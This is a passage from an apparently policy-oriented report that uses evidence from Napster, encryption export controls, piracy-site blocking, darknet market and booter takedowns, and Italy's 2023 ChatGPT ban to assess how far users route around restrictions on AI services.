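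From September 2003, the record industry also sued individual users. Vázquez gives the example of Jammie Thomas-Rasset, whom a court ordered to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs on Kazaa. The penalties were severe but rare. A user with a one in 100,000 chance of having to pay $200,000 would face an expected cost of $2.

Some evidence suggests that the suits deterred people anyway. In surveys by the Pew Internet Project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, then rose to 18% by February 2004. But people who had read about the lawsuits may have been less willing to admit to downloading. *Is P2P Dying or Just Hiding?* (Karagiannis et al., 2004) measured network traffic instead and found no decline in file-sharing, although programs had begun to disguise it. Traffic is also an imperfect measure, since a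 few people moving large video files can produce more of it than many people copying songs. Both results could be right if casual users stopped and committed ones carried on.

Licensed services were the other change. Apple opened its iTunes Store in 2003 with songs at $0.99 each, and Spotify followed in 2008 with subscriptions. Vázquez credits them with showing that people would pay for music online if it was affordable and easy to use, and streaming now provides most of the industry's revenue. This fits Gomes's expectation that a supervised alternative keeps users where they can be observed. Enforcement may also have helped, since lawsuits had made the competing networks riskier and less reliable. Both influences arrived in the same years, so we can't separate their effects.

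### Why Biddle and colleagues expected copying to continue

Biddle and colleagues, four engineers at Microsoft, wrote the best-known contemporary account of why copying networks survive. They use "darknet" for any collection of networks and technologies that people use to share digital content, including discs passed between friends. Their argument has three assumptions:

- some users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy;
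- users will copy it if they can and if it interests them;
- fast connections link the users.

If these assumptions hold, copy protection has to be perfect to work, because one unprotected copy can supply everybody else. The same logic applies to an open-weight model once somebody removes its safeguards and others download the modified version.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" lists five things a darknet needs: a way to put items in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, a means of searching and somewhere to store copies. Legal action had mostly attacked search, and Biddle and colleagues considered it partly successful. It had effectively closed the central music sites and Napster. Gnutella and Kazaa were also vulnerable, because most of their content came from a small minority of users, whom lawyers could identify and sue. A study of Gnutella in 2000 had found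 that almost 70% of users shared nothing, and that the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses to searches. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) summarised the paper more simply, as saying that there is no way to stop file-sharing as long as people want to share files.

Biddle and colleagues expected that if the large networks closed, sharing would retreat into small groups of friends. These groups would be almost impossible to police but worse to use, since members could see only what others in the group had. Popular files would still spread, because people belong to several groups and carry files between them. Although their paper is the one most often cited for the futility of enforcement, they wrote that the effect of copy protection depends on how fast files spread. Even weak protection is highly effective among isolated groups, but no protection, however sophisticated, is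 useful if files reach everybody instantly. Nobody had measured this speed, and they called for measurements.

Biddle and colleagues use "widely distributed" to mean distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they expressly exclude military, industrial and personal secrets. The weights of a closed model are an industrial secret, so the paper's first assumption fails unless somebody steals or publishes them. The argument covers open-weight models after release, but it doesn't establish that a closed model's capabilities will spread.

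### Avoiding a law and changing it

In Wu's account, people burdened by a law can try to change it, usually by lobbying, or avoid it by making detection less likely. Lobbying requires organisation, but a single programmer can write avoidance software that millions of unorganised people can then use. Wu compares this programmer to a tax lawyer, who exploits specific gaps in a law but cannot rewrite it.

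Wu argued that file-sharing exploited two weaknesses particular to copyright. First, copyright holders had always enforced their rights against gatekeepers, the few businesses able to copy on a mass scale, and file-sharing removed them. Second, ordinary people did not think home copying was wrong. A 1989 congressional study found that 63% thought it acceptable to tape music for a friend, while 76% thought it unacceptable to sell copies, and file-sharing programs felt like taping for a friend. Wu concluded that only a few other areas of law have comparable weaknesses, and noted that the vast majority of laws had suffered no such breakdown in compliance.

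Restrictions on AI services share at least the first weakness, since they rely on orders to developers, hosts and cloud companies. Whether they share the second probably depends on the use. Few people would feel guilty about running a local model to summarise a document after their usual service closed, and in most places it would be legal. This makes switching easier for them than it was for file-sharers, who had to accept some legal risk. But Biddle and colleagues expected companies to obey copyright law and police their own networks, and a business that depends on an AI service would probably be cautious about an unapproved replacement.

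File-sharing and open-weight models also differ in who pays for new work. Wu argues that file-sharers could take music for free because less technical customers kept buying it, which kept musicians and record companies in business. Each new open-weight model is funded by a developer that chooses to give the weights away. If that developer stops publishing, the supply of new models ends, whereas new songs kept coming out despite file-sharing.

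### Control without complete control

Three years later, Wu put more weight on what governments can do. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu (2006) argue that governments rule online behaviour mainly through intermediaries within their territory, such as internet providers, search engines and payment companies. This control works by making an activity more expensive or troublesome. It can work without making the activity impossible, just as laws against theft can work without stopping every thief.

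One of their main examples is a French case against the American company Yahoo. In 2000, a court ordered Yahoo to block people in France from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said it could not tell where its users were. Technical experts told the court that internet addresses would identify about 70% of French users, and that asking the remaining users for their nationality would raise the figure to around 90%. The judge thought this was good enough and kept the order in place. Yahoo, which had a subsidiary in France, soon banned such items from its auction site altogether.

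On this view, the relevant comparison is between how hard Kazaa was to use and how easy Napster was in 2000, so the fact that Kazaa outlived Napster proves little. Kazaa users faced fake files, unwanted advertising software and the risk of a lawsuit, and many people were eventually willing to pay a dollar to avoid that trouble.

The argument seems right for music, where the harm is roughly proportional to the number of people copying, so a measure that stops 90% of them prevents most of the harm. It also applies to similar AI harms, such as spam or cheap fraud. It is much less reassuring where a handful of capable people could do most of the damage, because they are the most likely to get around the measure.

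### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine testing 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998, could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would take it about 10²⁰ years.

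For much of the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. Americans could buy and use stronger products at home. Because the controls restricted American suppliers selling abroad but not foreign suppliers, they are a closer parallel to a unilateral limit on AI than the Napster case is.

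Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files, shows how little export controls could do to stop a determined user. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released it in June 1991 with 128-bit keys, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, since the controls did not cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

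Suppliers also worked around the controls or outside their reach. Two programmers in Australia wrote SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web traffic, and its successor OpenSSL became one of the most widely used encryption libraries in the world. Another Australian program, Fortify, converted the export version of the Netscape web browser to full strength. In early 1999 RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, opened an Australian subsidiary to sell products it could not export from the United States. These specific decisions come closer to showing displacement than the aggregate figures do.

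### Counting foreign products

Hoffman and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, 1999), 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. They also collected foreign advertisements warning customers that American products might involve red tape and weak encryption.

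The survey provides strong evidence that overseas buyers could find substitutes, but much weaker evidence that the controls created those substitutes. It did not estimate how many products foreign companies would have made without the controls. It also counted products rather than users, so a program with ten customers counted as much as one with ten million.

A later survey gives a rough idea of the missing baseline. In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. They were arguing against proposals to make American companies build in police access, on the grounds that customers could easily switch to foreign products. But by then the United States had allowed exports of strong encryption for 16 years, and foreign companies were still making hundreds of products. Some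 of this may be a legacy of the 1990s, and the two surveys used different methods. Still, it suggests that much of the foreign production in 1999 was ordinary diffusion.

In January 2000, the government gave up most of the policy. Companies could now export retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed countries, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the authorities. The availability of foreign products was one of the industry's main arguments for the change, alongside lost sales and court challenges on free-speech grounds.

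### The weak encryption that people actually used

Other people never looked for a substitute for the weaker encryption in exported software. Netscape produced a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for export. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Millions of people kept using such versions because they came with the software they already had. Lotus Notes, an office program, offered foreign customers 64-bit keys from 1996, but gave 24 of those bits to the US National Security Agency, so the agency had to guess only 40.

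PGP was free and strong throughout this period, but few people adopted it. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave 12 people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt an email with PGP, and most of them failed. A freely available substitute does little for people who can't use it. The controls therefore had the most effect on people who accepted the default settings and the least on those whose messages intelligence agencies would most have wanted to read. Commey's distinction between sophisticated and opportunistic users predicts much the same pattern.

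The weak versions also outlasted the policy. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support, and many websites kept the old export methods available for compatibility. In 2015, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which somebody who can intercept the connection tricks both sides into using one of these old methods. FREAK worked against OpenSSL among others, so even the library with Australian roots had inherited weaknesses from the American rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) describes Logjam. After a week of preparatory calculations for a commonly used 512-bit number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. They estimated that this exposed 7% of the million most popular websites.

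The encryption export controls shaped common software for more than two decades, even though anybody could get round them in 1991. That is strong evidence that controls can have an effect even when they are easy to evade. It hardly recommends the policy, though, because the people left exposed included Americans, whom the controls were never meant to affect.

### Songs, ciphers and AI models

Both cases involved products that were easy to reproduce in full, so a substitute did not have to be much worse than the original. A song copied from Kazaa was the same song that Napster users had shared, and songs don't go out of date. Encryption methods had been published, so a competent programmer could turn one into working software without a large budget.

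An existing open-weight model, like a song on Napster, can be copied repeatedly without losing quality. A 600-gigabyte model takes a little over 13 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Search, which was Napster's weak point, is also less of a problem for models, because a small number of them will satisfy most people, whereas music fans wanted millions of different songs. Biddle and colleagues expected even isolated groups of friends to share popular items efficiently. However, running the largest models takes far more hardware than playing a song did.

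Anyone with a compact disc could add songs to Napster, so there was no practical way to stop new music from getting in. But only an organisation that can pay for training can release a new frontier model, unless someone steals one or distils a weaker version. Controls on chips can restrict that training, and nothing comparable existed for music or ciphers. A downloaded model also stays as capable as it was at release, while closed models keep improving. The two histories are therefore good evidence that a government can't take back what developers have already published, but they give little reason to expect that somebody will publish an equivalent of whatever it restricts next.

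Neither case has a control group, and between 1999 and 2003 broadband, cheap storage and CD burners would have increased copying regardless of the law. Both cases are also famous because the workarounds were visible. Restrictions that people mostly obey attract less attention, so well-known cases probably make restrictions seem to fail more often than they do.

Because of the export rules, Netscape sold the same browser at the same time with 128-bit keys for customers inside the United States and 40-bit keys for those outside. This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. No similar comparison exists for the growth of foreign encryption companies or the rise of Kazaa.

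## Studies of website, darknet market and attack-service closures

Researchers have measured the effects of later closures better than those of Napster's closure, because they could compare people, countries or films that a closure affected heavily with others that it affected little. Their studies cover sites offering pirated films, anonymous drug markets, and websites that sell attacks on other websites. Most of the studies count visits, sales or attacks and don't follow individual users from one service to the next, so they usually measure total activity better than the displacement rate.

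### Megaupload

Megaupload was a cyberlocker, a site where users stored files and shared links to them, and many of the files were pirated films. The US Department of Justice closed it on 19 January 2012 and seized its servers, which took 25 petabytes of material off the internet within days.

*Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) used differences between 12 countries to estimate how Megaupload's closure affected legal film sales. In December 2011, just under 2% of American internet users had visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with 17% in Spain. If the closure sent people to legal sellers, digital film sales should have risen most where the site had been most popular, and they did. For each extra percentage point of earlier use, weekly sales rose about 2.5% to 3.3% further above the country's previous trend. Rentals followed a similar pattern. Over the 18 weeks after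 the closure, the studios' digital revenue was 6.5% to 8.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. The same calculation for the following winter, when nothing comparable had closed, found no such effect.

This is good evidence that some users moved to legal services, but it implies that few did. The estimated gain was between 53,500 and 66,400 extra sales and rentals a week, while Megaupload had about 24 million visitors in those countries in the month before it closed. That is one extra transaction a week for every 360 to 450 visitors. The data cover only three studios and leave out DVDs, cinemas and subscriptions, so the true number of users who switched was larger. Even so, the result is consistent with most former users continuing to pirate films or watching fewer of them.

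*Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) reports that rival cyberlockers, fearing similar charges, also shut down or cut back their services after Megaupload closed. One of them, Fileserve, let people download only files they had uploaded themselves, which made it useless for sharing films. The sales increase therefore measures the combined effect of losing Megaupload and part of its competition.

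Peukert and his co-authors studied cinemas instead of digital sales. Among 308 films in 14 countries, they compared those that had been available through Megaupload with those that had not. On average, the films that had been available did worse after the shutdown. Films on wide release gained relative to medium-sized ones, while films that had opened on few screens lost. The proposed explanation is that people who watch a pirated copy recommend the film to others, and small films without advertising budgets depend on those recommendations.

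The size of these estimates is hard to believe. The estimated gain for wide releases is 273%, with a 90% confidence interval from 47% to 843%, and only about 145 of the weekly observations for the comparison films come from after the shutdown. The contrast between large and small films is more plausible than any individual estimate. If it is real, closing an illegal service can hurt some of the businesses that the closure was meant to protect.

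### Kino.to

Kino.to was a German site that organised links to films and television programmes, most of them stored on cyberlockers that other people ran. Police closed it without warning on 8 June 2011. At the time it received 79% of visits to unlicensed video sites in Germany.

*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used records of every web page that 20,000 people visited on their computers during 2011, with 5,000 people each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Almost nobody outside Germany used the pirate site kino.to, so the other three countries served as the comparison group. After kino.to was shut down, its former users reduced their visits to pirate sites by 27% relative to that group.

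These figures imply a displacement rate of about 66%. If kino.to supplied 79 of every 100 visits and total visits fell by 27, then 52 of the 79 lost visits were replaced by visits to other sites. The true rate may well be higher, because 79% is the site's share of the whole market and its share among its own users must have been larger. The 27% also averages users' proportional changes, so a light user counts as much as a heavy one.

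The reduction was largest in the first five weeks. Then a new site called kinoX.to opened, and by the end of the year total visits were almost back to their old level, although former kino.to users still visited pirate sites less than before. KinoX.to, an older rival called movie2k.to and a group of 17 smaller sites now had roughly a third of the market each. Aguiar and colleagues expected this to make later enforcement more expensive and less effective, at least in the short run, because there was no longer one dominant site to close. The fragmentation was limited in that each new site still had an operator whom police could in principle arrest.

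The study also reports that piracy in Germany fell by 4.5% overall. This is an average across all the Germans in the sample, not the fall in total traffic. Of those Germans, 83% had never visited kino.to, and most of that group did not use pirate sites at all, so their behaviour could hardly change. The 27% figure better reflects the closure's effect on the people it affected.

However, among Germans who had never used kino.to, those who read news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The increase came mainly from readers of articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. This group had only 100 people, and people who click on such articles may already have been curious about piracy. But the finding fits the rest of the study, in which users who already knew of a second pirate site switched to other sites more readily than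 those who had relied on kino.to alone.

Few people switched to legal video. Aguiar and colleagues found no increase in visits to licensed online services or to Amazon's DVD pages, and only a 2.6% increase in visits to cinema websites among people who had used no other pirate site. Legal options in Germany were limited in 2011. Netflix did not arrive until 2014, and people who wanted to watch films legally online mostly had to pay for each one.

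### Blocking one site and blocking many

British court orders provided the most direct comparison between blocking one site and blocking several at once. In 2012 the courts ordered the main internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site. They ordered blocks on 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The sites stayed online, and users could get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

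Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied all three waves with records from a company that tracks volunteers' web use. The blocks applied to nearly everybody, so Britain had no unaffected group. The researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all, reasoning that a block would affect heavy users more. They had individual records for 24,620 people in 2014, but only averages for ten groups of users in each of the earlier waves. The data for each wave covered the three months before the blocks and the three months after.

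Visits to the blocked sites fell by 80% or more each time. What users did next differed between the waves:

- After the single block in 2012, heavier users of The Pirate Bay made more visits to other torrent sites and to VPN services. Their use of paid streaming sites did not show a lasting increase.
- After the 19 blocks in 2013, visits to unblocked cyberlockers fell and affected users visited paid streaming sites 8% more than they would have otherwise. Visits to unblocked torrent sites did not fall, and VPN use rose.
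- After the 53 blocks in 2014, visits to unblocked piracy sites fell and visits to paid streaming sites rose by 7% to 12%.

The 2012 figures suggest that displacement was only partial, although the result is often taken to mean that users simply went elsewhere. Among the heaviest users, monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 per person to 12, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103, an increase about a tenth the size of the fall. Visits may understate displacement because they don't measure downloads, and users may have found everything they wanted in fewer visits or on a substitute missing from the researchers' list.

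Danaher and colleagues think the joint blocks worked because they made it harder to find and learn to use another site. Someone who loses one site probably knows a second, but someone who loses 20 may not know another that works and is free of malware. Fear caused by a large wave of blocks fits the evidence less well, because it should have reduced visits to all kinds of piracy site, and the 2013 blocks did not reduce visits to unblocked torrent sites. The cyberlockers lost visitors because some of the blocked sites had linked to them.

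It is uncertain how much the blocks reduced piracy. In 2014, heavy users of the blocked sites were already visiting other piracy sites slightly less before the blocks, and Danaher and colleagues make no claim about how much of the later fall the blocks caused. People selected for heavy use over three months would also tend to use piracy sites less in the next three, even without the blocks. That tendency could not explain why they visited paid services more, so the evidence for that increase is stronger. The increase was small, at 7% to 12%, or about one extra visit per affected person every four to six months.

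The three waves differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, four months before the first block, and paid streaming was much better established by the second and third waves. The later waves also added to the earlier ones, so by 2014 users faced many more blocks than the 53 new ones. The later, broader blocks moved people to legal services when the first had not, but it is not possible to tell from this comparison how much of the change was due to blocking more sites and how much to there being legal services worth switching to.

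Film studios supplied the sales data for the Megaupload study, and the research centre behind both that study and the British one receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association. Both papers state that the industry had no editorial control, and Brett Danaher says in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre guarantees his right to publish regardless of the studios' views. The finding that a single block failed was also unwelcome for the industry.

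### Darknet drug markets

Darknet markets are websites where anonymous sellers advertise drugs and other illegal goods, usually for payment in Bitcoin. People can reach them only with software that hides the locations of users and servers. Buyers rely on ratings from earlier customers, so sellers depend on their reputations, which a closure can destroy.

In November 2014, police in several countries closed a number of darknet markets in Operation Onymous, though two of the largest survived. Van Buskirk, Bruno and colleagues (2017), in *The Recovery of Online Drug Markets Following Law Enforcement and Other Disruptions*, counted seller names on 39 markets between October 2013 and November 2015. The number fell by 627 after the operation, then grew as fast as before. It fell by 910 in March 2015, when the operators of Evolution, the largest remaining market, disappeared with their customers'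 money, but growth resumed again. The study has no comparison group, so it uses the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without these disruptions. The number of names may also exceed the number of sellers, because one person can trade under several.

In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) also found that Onymous had limited effects. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, yet prices did not rise. In Becker and colleagues' model, enforcement reduces drug use by making supply more expensive. The stable prices suggest that the remaining sellers could meet demand at much the same cost, and that Onymous therefore did little to reduce drug use in this way.

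Operation Bayonet, in July 2017, was designed to exploit users' migration from one market to another. Police closed AlphaBay, then the largest market, after Dutch police had secretly taken control of another, Hansa. Many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa, where police collected information about them for about two weeks before closing it too. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, followed sellers who later appeared on the largest surviving market. Sellers from Hansa behaved more cautiously than those from AlphaBay or from markets closed in earlier years, and more of them started again under new identities. A new identity protects sellers from police who know the old one, but they lose the ratings that attracted buyers.

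*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions to study 24 unexpected market closures caused by police raids or fraud. Most users who migrated went to a single other market, usually the one with the most trade, and their trading volume recovered quickly. As with file-sharing networks, size attracts users, so they can all move to the same market without anybody organising it.

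The study is the best evidence of how displaced users choose a new market. However, migrating users are by definition those who carried on trading elsewhere, so a rapid recovery in their trade does not show how many others stopped. The migrants had also been more active than the users who did not reappear. Casual customers seem to have left after closures while committed ones stayed, which matches the pattern in file-sharing and encryption.

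### Paid denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a website or home connection with traffic so that legitimate users can't get through. Services called booters sell such attacks for a few tens of dollars a month, often to people with little technical skill. Booters are useful for this question because researchers can count attacks directly, and the count should fall if customers of a closed booter stop attacking but not if they move to another one.

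*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions and estimated how far the number of attacks departed from its usual trend and seasonal pattern. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single booter reduced attacks significantly, but only briefly.

Two wider disruptions reduced attacks for longer. In October 2016, HackForums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks worldwide. The forum made this decision itself, after bad publicity, and did not shut down the booters' own sites. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 booter websites and prosecutors charged several people with running such services. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

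The study also covers a campaign aimed at customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that these attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept growing. The two countries might have diverged for other reasons, but the result contrasts with kino.to, where publicity sent some readers towards piracy. Nearly half the German articles named other sites, while the British advertisements contained only a warning.

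A larger campaign began in December 2022, when American authorities and their partners seized 48 booter domains, followed by 13 more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the sites seized in the first wave came back under new addresses, after a median of one day. All those in the second wave came back, after a median of two days. But the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, even though they looked almost identical to the originals.

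The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, and the second had little visible effect. No effect on attack numbers lasted longer than about six weeks. Vu and colleagues did find signs of cumulative damage in online discussions, where users had become more worried about their safety and some operators decided to quit. The returning sites lost most of their visitors, but total attacks recovered within weeks, which suggests that much of the demand moved to services the police had not seized.

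### The closures compared

In the table, "not measured" means that the study could not observe the quantity, as is usually the case for the share of users who moved.

| Closure | Single or joint | Share of users who moved | Time to recovery | Change in total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaupload, 2012 (Danaher and Smith) | Single, but rivals cut back | Not measured | No clear reversal in 18 weeks | Legal digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5%; piracy not measured |
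| Kino.to, 2011 (Aguiar and colleagues) | Single | About two-thirds of visits, on a rough estimate | Began after 5 weeks, nearly complete in 6 months | Visits to pirate sites down 27% among former users |
| The Pirate Bay, UK, 2012 (Danaher and colleagues) | Single | Not measured; visits to other torrent sites rose | Not measured | No lasting rise in legal use |
| 19 sites, UK, 2013 (same study) | Joint | Not measured | Effect persisted for the 3 months observed | Legal use up 8%; cyberlocker visits down |
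| 53 sites, UK, 2014 (same study) | Joint | Not measured | Effect persisted for the 3 months observed | Legal use up 7–12%; piracy down by an uncertain amount |
| Operation Onymous, 2014 (Van Buskirk and colleagues) | Joint, but large markets survived | Not measured | Growth resumed at its earlier rate | 627 fewer seller names at first |
| 24 darknet closures (ElBahrawy and colleagues) | Mostly single | Not given here; most migrants chose one market | Quick, among migrants | Migrants' trade recovered |
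| HackForums section, 2016 (Collier and colleagues) | Shared advertising venue | Not measured | 13 weeks | Fewer attacks worldwide |
| 15 booters, 2018 (same study) | Joint, with charges | Not measured | At least 10 weeks | Attacks down by about a third |
| 48 booters, 2022 (Vu and colleagues) | Joint | Not measured | About 6 weeks at most | Attacks down 20–40% |
| 13 booters, 2023 (same study) | Joint, repeated | Not measured | No clear fall to recover from | Little change |

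Several of these studies ended while the effect was still present, so the recovery times they report depend partly on how long they ran. The studies also measure outcomes too differently to rank the closures by the size of their effects.

### Why some effects lasted longer

Closing several sites together generally worked better than closing one, but the number of sites is a poor predictor of how long the effect lasts. Seizing 48 booters in 2022 had a shorter effect than seizing 15 in 2018 or closing one section of a single forum, HackForums. The duration seems to depend on how much usable supply remains and how quickly somebody can restore the rest. HackForums was a chokepoint of sorts because many booters found their customers there.

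Megaupload was harder to rebuild than kino.to, which helps to explain why the two closures had different effects. Danaher and colleagues point out that closing Megaupload removed the files themselves, while closing kino.to removed only a convenient set of links to files that were still online. A new site could reproduce the links in weeks, but nobody could quickly upload 25 petabytes again. Their review of earlier research also found that actions that removed the source material tended to increase legal sales, while actions against a single route to it did not.

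Danaher and colleagues cite a Swedish law that made it easier to pursue file-sharers. Music sales then rose by 36% for six months but fell back as enforcement slackened, which suggests that authorities have to sustain enforcement. Yet repeating a measure may not add much once people have adapted to it. The second wave of booter seizures accomplished little, perhaps because it was smaller and operators had learned to prepare replacements.

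Loss of trust made Hansa's sellers abandon their reputations and kept customers away from reopened booters, but there is no evidence in either case that it reduced total trade for long. Its main effect may be to make each new service smaller and less reliable, which would still discourage people who were only mildly interested.

A legal alternative gives displaced users somewhere harmless to go. Legal alternatives were largely missing in Germany in 2011 but available in Britain by 2013, and the results of the closures differ in line with this. In *The Decline of Online Piracy*, Quintais and Poort (2019) credit markets, not enforcement, with reducing infringement. The British evidence suggests that markets and enforcement can work together, since legal use rose most among people whose usual sites had been blocked. A legal alternative isn't always necessary, however. There is no lawful way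 to knock a stranger offline, yet attacks still fell for weeks at a time after booter closures, presumably because some customers stopped buying them.

### Which conditions apply to AI

The difficulty of rebuilding after a shutdown is a useful comparison for AI, and it differs between closed and open-weight models. Withdrawing a closed model resembles the Megaupload seizure, because the model itself becomes unavailable and replacing it takes far more than a new web address. A booter can return in a day because its operator still has the software, but a rival AI developer can't train an equivalent frontier model that quickly, although it may already have one. Delisting an open-weight model is closer to closing kino.to, since the copies survive and somebody only has to tell people where they are.

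Closing several services at once matters for AI for the same reason as it did for piracy in Britain, but closing only one would probably have even less effect on ordinary AI use than on piracy. Danaher and colleagues attribute the success of joint blocks to the difficulty of finding another trustworthy site. Someone who loses access to a chatbot can easily find another, because its competitors advertise openly and are legal to use. However, few companies can supply the most capable models, so a joint restriction on those would have fewer targets than the piracy or booter campaigns. These companies are in different countries, a problem the British courts avoided by ordering domestic internet providers to block the sites.

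Fear and distrust are much less likely to deter AI users from moving. Customers of drug markets and booters worried that the next service might be run by the police or by a thief. An AI user who switches to another lawful service has no reason to worry about arrest, and one who runs a downloaded model does not have to trust an operator with each request. A modified model from an unknown source may still be faulty or come with malicious software. But AI users have no equivalent of the ratings that sellers lose when a market closes, and someone who runs a model locally does not need other users to move too. The network effects that helped darknet markets to re-form, and that limited people to a few large destinations, therefore hardly apply.

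The legal alternative is the condition that differs most between piracy and AI. In the piracy studies, moving to a lawful service counts as success. With AI, the most convenient lawful alternative to a service that has been shut down may be an open-weight model, which is the outcome critics of restriction warn about. A government would therefore need to know which services displaced users chose. The web-tracking software used in these studies would record a visit to a rival chatbot but miss a request to a model running on the user's own computer.

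## Natural experiments: when an AI service is switched off

Governments have rarely cut off a popular AI service that people were already using, so there are few cases to study. Most of the research is on programmers, because many of them work in public on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code that records who changed what and when. These records are fairly good evidence of what happened to people's work when a service disappeared, but much weaker evidence of what people used instead.

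### Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that its developer, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. Italians regained access on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was a good natural experiment because it came suddenly and neighbouring countries kept the service. Its results apply to ChatGPT four months after its launch, when programmers relied on it far less than they rely on the coding tools of 2026.

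The first study appeared within three weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half its initial 2.4%, in the first two business days, then recovered. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

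Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced their earlier paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which had different results. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians resolved fewer issues, GitHub's term for bug reports and requests. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty answers had been slowing these users down.

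Both versions found that Italians looked for ways round the block. On Google's relative scale of 0 to 100, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points above an estimate built from other EU countries on the first working day, and 21 points above it on average over the week. Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, has unlisted entry points called bridges that are harder to block. The number of Italians using bridges rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures don't measure how many ChatGPT users regained access. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, so people may have used them mainly at home.

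A programmer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN evaded the ban but did not move to another channel. OpenAI still received the requests and could still suspend the account. The rise in VPN searches is therefore not evidence that users moved to open-weight models, although critics of restriction sometimes cite it as evidence of displacement. Few open-weight models would have been an acceptable replacement in April 2023.

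Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed developers for longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They compared Italy with France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 GitHub users. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT came back, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems increased by 9.6%.

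The two research groups disagree about who benefited from ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues find the largest productivity gains among novices, but in the other study novices' output rose without ChatGPT. They argue that the other study's four-day window is too short, because software projects go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. The studies also cover different countries and measure output differently, which could explain some of the disagreement.

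If the 6.4% fall in output is right, displacement was incomplete, because people who had fully replaced ChatGPT's benefit would not have produced less. Calculating a displacement rate would also require knowing how much ChatGPT had been adding to output. If losing it with no replacement would have cut output by 10%, workarounds and substitutes preserved roughly a third of the benefit. If the cut would have been 6.4%, they preserved none. Bonabi and colleagues concluded that any use of VPNs or other models by developers was unlikely to have affected their estimates much, which fits the second case better.

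Another weakness of output as a measure of displacement is that it can hold steady because people found a substitute, because the service had not been helping them, or because few of them had been using it. The 2024 null result is compatible with all three explanations.

### Scientists in countries without legal access

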